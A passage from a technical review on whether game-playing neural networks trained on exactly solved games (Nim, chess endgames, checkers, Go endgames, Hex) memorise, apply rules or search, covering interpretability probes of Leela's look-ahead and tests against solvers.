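Two of the networks in Garrido Merchán's experiment, one for Nim and one for Wythoff's game, play perfectly, but only the Nim network calculates its moves. A language model wrote the weights of both, and Garrido Merchán checked their play against exact solvers in every position. The Nim network plays with three heaps of up to seven counters. It adds the heap sizes in binary without carrying and chooses the move that makes the total zero. In Wythoff's game, a player takes counters from one of two heaps, or the same number from both. The network for that game looks up its moves in stored entries for 57 of the 64 positions.

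Exact labels cannot show whether a network has memorised a table or calculates each value, because a network that is right on every position gets the same score however it works. It could also search, by working out future positions internally and comparing them. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how the network was built, testing it on positions unlike its training data, or changing its activations.

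Both methods use the same building block, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0 (a ReLU). Two such units can add binary digits $a$ and $b$ without carrying:

$$a \oplus b = \text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

A single unit can recognise one stored position. If $s$ is that position written as $n$ zeros and ones, $z$ is the number of zeros in it, and $x$ is the current position, then

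$$\text{match}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(x \cdot (2s - 1) + z - (n - 1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x = s$ and 0 otherwise. For $s = 101$, the input 101 gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, while 111 gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A network with one such unit per position is a table.

### Counting stored exceptions

Four of the ten networks combine rules with a table. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the rules are to complete a line if possible, otherwise to block the opponent's line, and so on. Stored entries override the rules in positions where they would choose a wrong move. The number of these exceptions per thousand positions is a rough measure of how far the rules compress perfect play:

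| Game | Positions | Stored exceptions | Per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5 board, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 | 7.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 17.7 |
| Othello, 4 × 4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 | 47.3 |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 | 136 |
| Wythoff's game | 64 | 57 | 890 |
| King and rook against king | 175,168 | all | 1,000 |
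| King and queen against king | 144,508 | all | 1,000 |

Dots and Boxes needs many exceptions because completing a box, which earns a point and another turn, is sometimes a mistake. Most correct moves in Connect Four follow from simple threats, so it needs few exceptions.

The number of exceptions depends on the rules as well as on the game. When another language model wrote its own networks from the same instructions, it also needed 751 exceptions in Connect Four but only 367 in Dots and Boxes. In Wythoff's game, the player to move loses when the heap sizes are $\lfloor n\varphi \rfloor$ and $\lfloor n\varphi^2 \rfloor$ for some whole number $n$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Garrido Merchán argues that no fixed-size network of these units can compute this formula for every $n$, because $\varphi$ is irrational. A network may therefore still need a table for a rule that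 has a short formula.

The figure for the two chess endgames is 1,000 only because the one exact version anyone has built stores every position. Another of Garrido Merchán's measurements implies a lower figure. The rules for king and rook choose a move that shortens the distance to mate in 6.99 per cent of positions, and those for king and queen do so in 39.06 per cent. Storing a better move for each of the other positions would take about 930 entries per thousand positions for king and rook, and 609 for king and queen. This would guarantee mate, because every move would bring it closer.

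### A network that never errs and rarely wins

The two chess networks found most or all mates in one, but against an opponent that always played the worst reply for them, the network with the rook won only 0.57 per cent of full games and the network with the queen won 9.13 per cent. The first lost its rook for nothing in 58.5 per cent of 3,000 games. The second never lost its queen, but in 90.87 per cent of games it reached the move limit, which was three times the length of the longest win.

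All 144,508 positions are wins for White, and White can spoil one only by giving stalemate or letting Black take the queen. The queen network does neither in any position, so its moves are perfect when judged by win, draw and loss. Only the distance to mate shows that it has no method for finishing the game.

A later version shows that the type of network does not cause the failure. The language model Claude Opus 5 first wrote rule-based networks that force mate against every defence from 8.66 per cent of the rook positions and 29.16 per cent of the queen positions. It then replaced the rules with stored distances to mate, which it had computed by retrograde analysis. The new networks win from every position, in at most sixteen moves with the rook and ten with the queen. A network can therefore play an endgame flawlessly without any calculation during the game.

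### King and pawn against king, learned from the table

Language models wrote those networks by hand, so their method is known. When a network learns from exact labels, its method has to be inferred. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, described the first use of neural networks on an endgame database. They trained small networks to classify positions with king and pawn against king (KPk) as won or drawn.

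In the first trials, which used 125 positions with White to move for training and another 125 for testing, the networks mostly memorised their examples. They were right on 92 to 100 per cent of the training positions but only 74 to 82 per cent of the new ones. Always answering "win" would have done about as well on a representative sample, since White wins 76.5 per cent of all such positions.

With Black to move, the networks scored 82 to 90 per cent on new positions, although only 58.4 per cent of all such positions are wins for White. These scores may owe little to learning, because the 32 inputs included concepts from chess books as well as the squares of the pieces. One input indicated whether the pawn could run to promotion before Black's king caught it. Haworth and Velliste cite a count in which such a run is enough to win in 36,958 of White's 48,795 won positions. A classifier that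 answered "win" in those positions and "draw" elsewhere would be right 86 per cent of the time. Comparing that figure with the networks' scores is only a rough guide, because some of the test positions were borderline cases from books.

Haworth and Velliste then trained on the whole table for White to move and reached 95 per cent accuracy. On the 20,643 positions with the pawn on the a-file, the hardest part, only 51 errors remained. In 42 of these, the result depends on whose turn it is. Some errors involve rules that nobody had given the network, such as the pawn's option to advance two squares on its first move. But both scores come from the training positions, so they measure how well the network reproduces the table, not whether it learned a rule.

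The network compressed the database less than the reported factor of 1.66 suggests. Haworth and Velliste compare the network's 78,912 bits (1,233 weights of 64 bits each) with 131,072 bits for the database. But one bit for each of the 81,664 positions would be enough, which is barely more than the network uses, even before adding a list of the roughly 4,000 positions it gets wrong. On the a-file, the network uses almost four times as many bits as there are labels, so in principle it had room to store every answer, although training rarely uses all the bits in a weight.

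Haworth and Velliste hoped the largest weights would point to new chess concepts, but they found that inferring concepts from weights is not easy and reported no new rules.

### What a network recovered from Chinook's databases

*Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data* (Wang, 2023) applied the same idea on a far larger scale, using the databases that the program Chinook used to solve checkers. The network received only the board, with no concepts from books, and predicted a win, draw or loss. The test set had 57.8 million positions with two to seven pieces, none of them in the training set.

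| Training positions | Correct on the test set |
|---|---|
| 202 million | 95.46% |
| 20 million | 95.11% |
| 2 million | 93.27% |
| 202,000 | 90.79% |

The last row rules out a plain table, because 202,000 stored answers would cover almost none of the test set. The network could still have learned a large collection of patterns that carry over to similar positions, since Wang drew the training and test positions at random from the same databases.

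A harder test used more pieces than the network had seen in training. After training on four pieces, it classified 82.7 per cent of six-piece positions correctly, and after training on five pieces, 82.9 per cent of seven-piece positions. In the seven-piece set, where one player has four pieces and the other three, it correctly classified 98 per cent of the wins and 92 per cent of the losses, but only 21 per cent of the draws. Favouring the player with more pieces would produce much the same result, so the overall score is weak evidence that the network had learned how such endgames work.

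Wang also kept the inner layers of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier on seven-piece positions, which is close to how a probe works. With layers trained on two to six pieces, this raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.2 per cent. A network trained entirely on seven-piece positions reached 95.8 per cent, and a control classifier on random, untrained layers reached 90.3 per cent. The classifier made about half as many errors with the learned layers as with the random ones, which suggests that the learned layers compute something useful with any number of pieces.

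To measure compression, Wang trained on the databases for two to five pieces. When the network was less than 80 per cent confident, the program looked one move ahead and used the network's predictions for the next positions. This combination was right 99.4 per cent of the time. Over all 146 million positions, that would leave about 909,000 errors, which take up 4.33 MB as a list. The network takes up another 2.13 MB, for a total of 6.46 MB. Storing every label in two bits would take roughly 35 MB. Chinook's compression method, which is exact, needs only 1.52 MB, less than the network without its list of errors.

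One of Wang's aims was to extract knowledge that human players could use. The retraining results suggest that the network had learned general patterns, but Wang did not find a way to put them into words.

### Predictions that differ

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the test, the network's size or its activations:

| Test | Stored table | Compact rule | Internal search |
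|---|---|---|---|
| A region left out of training | the network guesses | it stays correct | it stays correct |
| Wins longer than any in training | it guesses | it stays correct | it is correct up to a fixed depth |
| Errors on equally common positions | unrelated to depth | grouped where the rule fails | more frequent with depth |
| Size needed for a larger endgame | grows with the number of positions | barely grows | grows with the depth of search |
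| Changing a predicted future move | no effect | no effect | the chosen move can change |

Few trained networks are likely to match one column exactly. A network may combine many patterns, each of which covers a large group of positions. Sandmann and colleagues cite a study in which neural networks did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, even though arithmetic has a simple exact procedure. A game-playing network that works this way can do well on new positions that resemble its training positions, so the held-out positions have to be very different from those.

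In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves. They first removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. The network then solved 54.7 per cent of chess puzzles with positions of this kind, compared with 58.8 per cent of ordinary puzzles, so it had not merely stored answers for particular sets of pieces.

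Results on other unfamiliar boards were less clear. On ordinary positions with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, the network picked Stockfish's top move 30 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent on familiar positions. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights and four rooks, the match rate fell to 2 per cent, although 90 per cent of the network's moves were still legal. A player with that much material may have dozens of winning moves, and the test counts only one of them as correct. Exact labels would avoid this problem in endgames small enough for a tablebase. For example, a researcher could leave every position with two white queens out of the training data, then test the network on those positions and count any move that preserves the win as correct.

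KPk is convenient for testing a network on longer wins than it was trained on, because Haworth and Velliste give the number of won positions at each distance. With White to move, a network could train on the 52,039 wins in which White can promote or give mate within nine plies, and be tested on the 10,431 that take longer. A memorised table of the shorter wins would not help with the longer ones, whereas a general rule would find them all. A network that had learned to recognise the shorter wins and could also look four plies ahead would find only the 3,980 wins of 11 and 13 plies.

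Longer wins usually start with the pawn further back. If the training set contained drawn positions with the pawn on its starting square but hardly any wins from that square, the network might learn that such positions are draws. The training set should therefore contain wins and draws in similar proportions for each position of the pawn.

A calculation with more steps has more chances to go wrong, so errors that rise with the distance to mate would fit calculation, whereas errors that depend on how rare a position is would fit stored patterns better. The Leela tests by Haque and colleagues do not distinguish between the two, because nobody had counted how often the positions occurred in training. Researchers therefore cannot compare deep and shallow positions that the network has seen equally often.

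*Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which replaces tables of strategies with neural networks, takes a network's much smaller number of parameters as a sign that it generalises. A network too small to hold the table must have compressed it, but a large network has not necessarily stored it. For example, the rule-based network for king and queen against king has 38.9 million parameters, or 269 for every position, but contains no table.

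A network cannot play full chess from a memorised table alone. One version of Leela has 109 million parameters, while there are 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions with seven pieces or fewer. But this version could store the results of a few small endgames, so we cannot tell from its size whether it plays any one of them from memory or by calculation.

### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

Researchers can test for search directly by intervening on predicted future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tried this on that version of Leela with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and separate activations for each square of the board, so a researcher can change what it stores at one square.

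They used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), Black's pawn has to take it (the second), and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (the third). If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before choosing a move.

Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from Leela's run on the changed board into its run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations at the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55,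 excluding the destination of the first move and the square they had changed.

They also found a route the information takes, through an attention head that often connects the destination of the third move to that of the first. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

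Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the "rook heads" from passing on information from the rook's new square. Across puzzles with more than three moves, blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests the network uses these heads to work out what the piece could do after it arrives.

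A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy. The same probe on an untrained network reached 15 per cent.

### Search or multi-move patterns?

Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and leave open whether it amounts to search, because they did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play. A published reply argues that the evidence fits pattern recognition equally well. A pattern can extend over several moves, such as "a knight can be sacrificed on g6 and a rook can then reach h4". Recognising this pattern would also depend on the activations at h4, so changing them would disrupt it. On this view, the network has learned many such patterns from examples and has no general procedure for any position.

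The reply also tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems in which only one move wins. Leela chose that move in slightly more than half. If it had found the moves by calculating a mate, its value head should have given a win probability close to 100 per cent. In the mating problems it solved, the average was about 40 per cent, however long the mate was, compared with about 30 per cent in those it did not solve. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a limited search.

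The defence of look-ahead is that many of these problems were too hard for Leela, which often found the first move because it looked natural. The original experiment reduced such lucky successes by leaving out every puzzle that the weaker network solved. This makes the evidence for look-ahead more convincing on the remaining puzzles, but those puzzles are a poor sample of ordinary chess. Both sides accept that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

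*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines look-ahead over more moves and along alternative lines. The same attention head carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third, when the moves' destinations followed a similar pattern. Reusing one mechanism at different depths is more like a procedure than a separate memory for each sequence. But the effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle, and the head mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate. The look-ahead appeared to reach its limit near the seventh move.

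Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela was almost equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is some evidence that Leela compares alternatives, the feature of search that the earlier paper had not tested. But a network that recognised two competing patterns would behave the same way. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

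Failure to play a calculated move would not settle the matter either, because later layers can override a solution that earlier ones have found.

Tablebases could make the dispute easier to test, because a program could search them for pairs of positions with the same legal sacrifice and follow-up, where a distant piece makes the sequence win in one position and fail in the other. The exact values would confirm the difference, and the distance to mate would show how many moves a player has to calculate to find it. Researchers could train a network on examples of a particular sacrifice and of a particular distant defender, but never on the two together. If the network still told the positions in each pair apart, and did so less reliably as the sequence grew longer, a general calculation would be a better explanation than a stored pattern. Researchers could then copy the activations at the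 distant piece's square from one position to the other to test whether the network used that piece to choose its first move.

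## Do results from small endgames and boards hold for the full game?

A complete tablebase includes many positions that players almost never reach. It also leaves out every position with more than a handful of pieces, and solved Hex boards similarly have fewer cells than larger, unsolved ones. A network's results on exact labels can therefore differ from its results in ordinary play. Researchers can correct for the rare positions by choosing or weighting their test positions differently. Correcting for the difference in size is harder, because nobody knows the exact value of most positions in the full game.

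### One network, two error rates

Suppose an endgame has a million positions, and that their frequency in play follows the law Neumann and Gros found in self-play, with $\alpha = 1$. The 10,000 most common positions are only 1 per cent of the table, but their share of the positions reached in play is

$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{10{,}000}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx \frac{9.79}{14.39} \approx 68\%.$$

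Now compare two made-up networks:

| | Errors, common positions | Errors, rare positions | Average over the table | Average in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1% | 4.0% | 3.96% | 1.35% |
| Network B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.50% | 2.16% |

For network A, the average over the table is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 4.0, and the average in play is 0.68 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 4.0. The choice of average changes A's error rate by a factor of three and also changes which network looks better. It can likewise change which of two probes looks better, or at which of two layers a single probe does.

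A researcher who has tested a network on every position in the table can calculate its average result in play without new labels, by weighting each position by how often it occurs. However, the weights depend on who is playing. When Neumann and Gros had Connect Four networks choose moves with very little randomness, frequently repeated positions made up 75 to 90 per cent of all those visited. Using human games does not avoid this problem. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their generated Hex boards may not occur in self-play, but note that annotated human games also differ from the positions AlphaZero reaches.

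The Connect Four program in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* matched the solver much more often on positions from its own games than on positions from random play. When training also used the solver, the program matched it on 76.8 per cent of the random positions, and the gap shrank from about 20 percentage points to eight. The random set was small, so the remaining gap could be chance. Reporting both kinds of test is safest, and Boige and colleagues did this with Connect Four positions from random and near-perfect play.

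Positions that are rare in ordinary games can still matter, because an opponent may aim for them. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and follows AlphaZero's design. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) cites an experiment in which opponents trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses beat it in over 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and over 97 per cent when it used some search.

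### KataGo on solved Go endgames

Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy stones. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues on their chess and Go experiments, explains why Go has no tablebases. Captures simplify a chess game until a table can list every remaining position, but Go does not simplify in this way.

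Some Go endgames can still be solved exactly because they split into separate regions, and a move in one region does not affect the others. A solver can analyse each region on its own and then combine the results, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo on four sets of positions:

- **Original problems:** 22 endgames from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White moves first and wins by half a point.
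- **Modified problems:** the same endgames, redrawn so that the solver can separate the regions.
- **Perfect games:** 126 positions from the solver's own play, starting from nine of the modified problems.
- **C.11 subsets:** 371 positions based on the eleventh problem, with some of its regions removed.

A move counted as correct if it preserved the best possible result. Each figure is an average over five runs. A search of 100 visits examines about 100 positions.

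| Test set | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 40.0% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 35.5% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 78.4% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets | 95.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

These results also depend heavily on the choice of positions. Without search, the strong network scores 95 per cent on all 541 positions pooled together, but most of them come from the easiest set. Its average across the four sets is 78 per cent. Many positions in the two easier sets have between four and ten correct moves, whereas the original and modified problems have only one or two.

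More search did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as Husna and Müller raised the search limit to 102,400 visits. In one problem, the policy head assigned a probability of 10 per cent to the only winning move and 35, 17 and 11 per cent to three losing moves. KataGo never chose the winning move, even with 200,000 visits, and estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, although the position is a win with perfect play.

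Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver, using 500 visits per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of the games that started from the "perfect games" positions. The talk reports this as 109 wins in 120 games, but with 100 visits instead of 500. The solver won all 120 games when it played White. The 120 starting positions come from only nine problems, so one difficult problem may account for several of KataGo's 11 losses.

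The strong network also showed a weakness on a stricter label, which accepts only the best move. In many positions, one move gains more in its region than any move elsewhere, which guarantees that it is correct, though other moves may also preserve the win. On 345 C.11 positions of this kind, the network without search always chose a winning move but chose the best one only 72.8 per cent of the time. Its perfect score on exact values therefore does not show that it had learned the relative values of the regions.

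The Go positions are closer to the full game than a five-piece chess endgame is, since most of the board is occupied or secured. But they are composed puzzles with half-point margins, so KataGo's error rate on them is weak evidence of how often it errs in ordinary endgames.

Researchers cited by Husna and Müller solved the whole game of Awari, which is related to Oware, and then checked two leading programs against the exact labels. Both programs were reputed to play almost perfectly, but they chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases.

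Even without exact labels, self-play can prove that a program makes mistakes in the full game. Haque and colleagues point out that perfect players would get the same result in every game from the same starting position. Suppose White wins 30 per cent of a program's self-play games, Black wins 10 per cent and the rest are drawn. Then at least 40 per cent of the games contain an outcome-changing mistake, whatever the exact value of the starting position.

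### What small Hex boards predict about larger ones

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) tested whether experiments on small Hex boards predict results on larger ones. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Every snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot on its board size. The best snapshots also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on all these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of 0.

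For each board size, Jones then found the highest rating that any network reached with a given amount of training computation. Between random and perfect play, the fitted rating is

$$\text{Elo} \approx 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $n$ is the width of the board. Ten times as much computation adds about 500 points, and one more row and column costs 430. Setting the rating to 0 gives the computation needed for perfect play. Each increase in width multiplies it by $10^{430/510}$, or about seven.

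Fits to the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes. The same formula implies that perfect play on an 11 × 11 board would take about 49 times as much computation as on 9 × 9. No solver could confirm that a network played perfectly at that size, because the exact value of most 11 × 11 positions is unknown.

"Perfect play" here means matching MoHex in games from the empty board. This makes a network a champion in Zhou and Riis's sense, but not an expert in every position. Jones trained separate networks for each board size, so the study shows that a trend in playing strength carries over to larger boards, but it doesn't show that a network's way of evaluating positions carries over too.

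The trend may not hold in other games. In Nim, the value head's accuracy fell steeply with each added heap. Network size may explain part of the difference. Jones allowed up to 1,024 neurons per layer on the 9 × 9 board, compared with two on 3 × 3, whereas Zhou and Riis kept the main layer at 128 units because adding layers made training unstable.

Training methods can also rank differently in a larger game. With one-move look-ahead, AVI beat AlphaZero on 7 × 7 Hex but did not beat MiniZero in Othello or 9 × 9 Go. Boige and colleagues note that the matches in these two larger games cannot show how far either program is from perfect play.

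### Moving one network to another board

Some networks can play on several board sizes with the same weights. *A transferable neural network for Hex* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes one that uses only neurons that do not depend on board size. The paper reports that the network, trained on one size, played well on others without further training.

*From Images to Connections* (2023) took two networks trained on 11 × 11 Hex and had them play each other on boards from 8 × 8 to 15 × 15. One was a convolutional network designed by Gao and colleagues, and the other was a graph network, which passes information along connections between cells. The convolutional network won on most sizes but became less effective on much larger boards. The graph network made far fewer mistakes in positions where distant parts of the board affect each other. Because the networks only played each other, the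 matches do not show how close either came to exact play, but a solver could check their moves on the 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 boards.

*Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) trained a graph network on a 5 × 5 chess board and tested it on the standard 8 × 8 board. With no training on 8 × 8 positions, the network reached a rating of 807 on the paper's own scale, compared with 667 for a small AlphaZero-style network trained on the full board. A few rounds of full-board training raised the graph network's rating to 1181, and 100 rounds raised it to 1876, so the 5 × 5 training had left out much of what the network needed for full chess. Rigaux and Kashima trained each network only once and did little to tune the AlphaZero version.

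What a network learns on a small board can mislead it on the full board. In one full-board game, the 5 × 5 network seemed to undervalue a knight. Rigaux and Kashima suggest that this is because knights have less room on the small board and are worth less there.

### Do shared weights mean shared calculations?

Some results from chess endgames probably hold for the full game, because the board is the same size and the same weights process both endgames and middlegames. The exact value of a middlegame position also depends on the endgames it can lead to, so a network that evaluates both well may reuse the same features.

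But one set of weights can still contain separate calculations. Suppose $e$ is 1 if a network's endgame features indicate a win and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the number of pieces. Two ordinary units can compute

$$u = \text{ReLU}\big(e - \text{ReLU}(p - 7)\big).$$

When seven or fewer pieces remain, $u$ equals $e$, and otherwise it is 0. If $e$ is always right in tablebase positions, a probe that reads $u$ would also be right in all of them, but it would give no information in the middlegame.

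Oware provides some evidence that a network can improve at one stage of a game while getting worse at another. Neumann and Gros followed their largest Oware network through training. Its error on late positions kept falling, while its error on early positions fell at first and then rose. They suggest that late positions have more stable training labels because the result is mostly settled by then. The errors do not show which parts of the network are active in each stage.

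### An experiment that would decide

Nobody appears to have published a probe trained on exact values, so whether one would work on larger positions is also untested. A chess experiment could have four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe at each layer on positions from real games with up to five pieces.
2. Test it unchanged on positions with six and seven pieces, and on the eight-piece positions in op1, all of which have exact labels.
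3. Test it on positions with ten to sixteen pieces, labelled by a deep search with a different program.
4. Fit a second probe on the larger positions and compare the two on new ones.

KataGo's failure with 200,000 visits shows that the labels in step 3 need care. A label is exact if the search proves that one side can force checkmate or a won tablebase position against every defence. Without such a proof, a high score is only an estimate. Using only proved labels would favour positions with short forced wins, so the researcher should report proved and estimated labels separately.

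Running the same search on eight-piece positions, with tablebases switched off, would show how often its estimates are wrong. If the label is "win" or "not a win", a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the probe's errors are independent of the search's, a probe with true accuracy $a$ will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1 - \varepsilon) + (1 - a)\,\varepsilon.$$

If $a$ is 90 per cent and $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent, the result is 88.4 per cent. The error rate may be higher with sixteen pieces than with eight, so this correction is a minimum.

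The two probes together would distinguish three possibilities. A probe "works" here if it beats the same controls as before, including a raw board and an untrained network.

| Probe from small endgames | Probe from larger positions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | the network represents the result in a similar way in both |
| fails | works | the information is there, but in a different form |
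| fails | fails | a linear probe cannot read it from that layer in larger positions |

Wang's checkers experiment suggests that the middle row is a real possibility, because the classifier trained on positions with fewer pieces did much worse on seven-piece positions than the classifier retrained on them. A classifier on random layers also did well after training on seven-piece positions, so the retrained classifier's success would mean little without that control.

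The first probe could also fail just because extra pieces shift all its scores by a similar amount, so that it labels nearly every position a win while still ranking the positions correctly. Refitting only the constant for each label on a few hundred positions with more pieces would correct this. Conversely, a probe that only detects material would seem to transfer, because the side with more material usually wins in the middlegame. Testing on positions with equal material would rule that out.

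Hex would avoid most of the labelling problem. With a network that accepts several board sizes, a researcher could fit a probe on 7 × 7 positions and test it on 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 positions, using exact labels from a solver. The probe needs an input of the same length on every board, so it would have to read activations averaged over all the cells. Averaging discards the location of each activation, so a failure on the larger boards would count against transfer only if a new probe, fitted on those boards with the same averages, succeeded.
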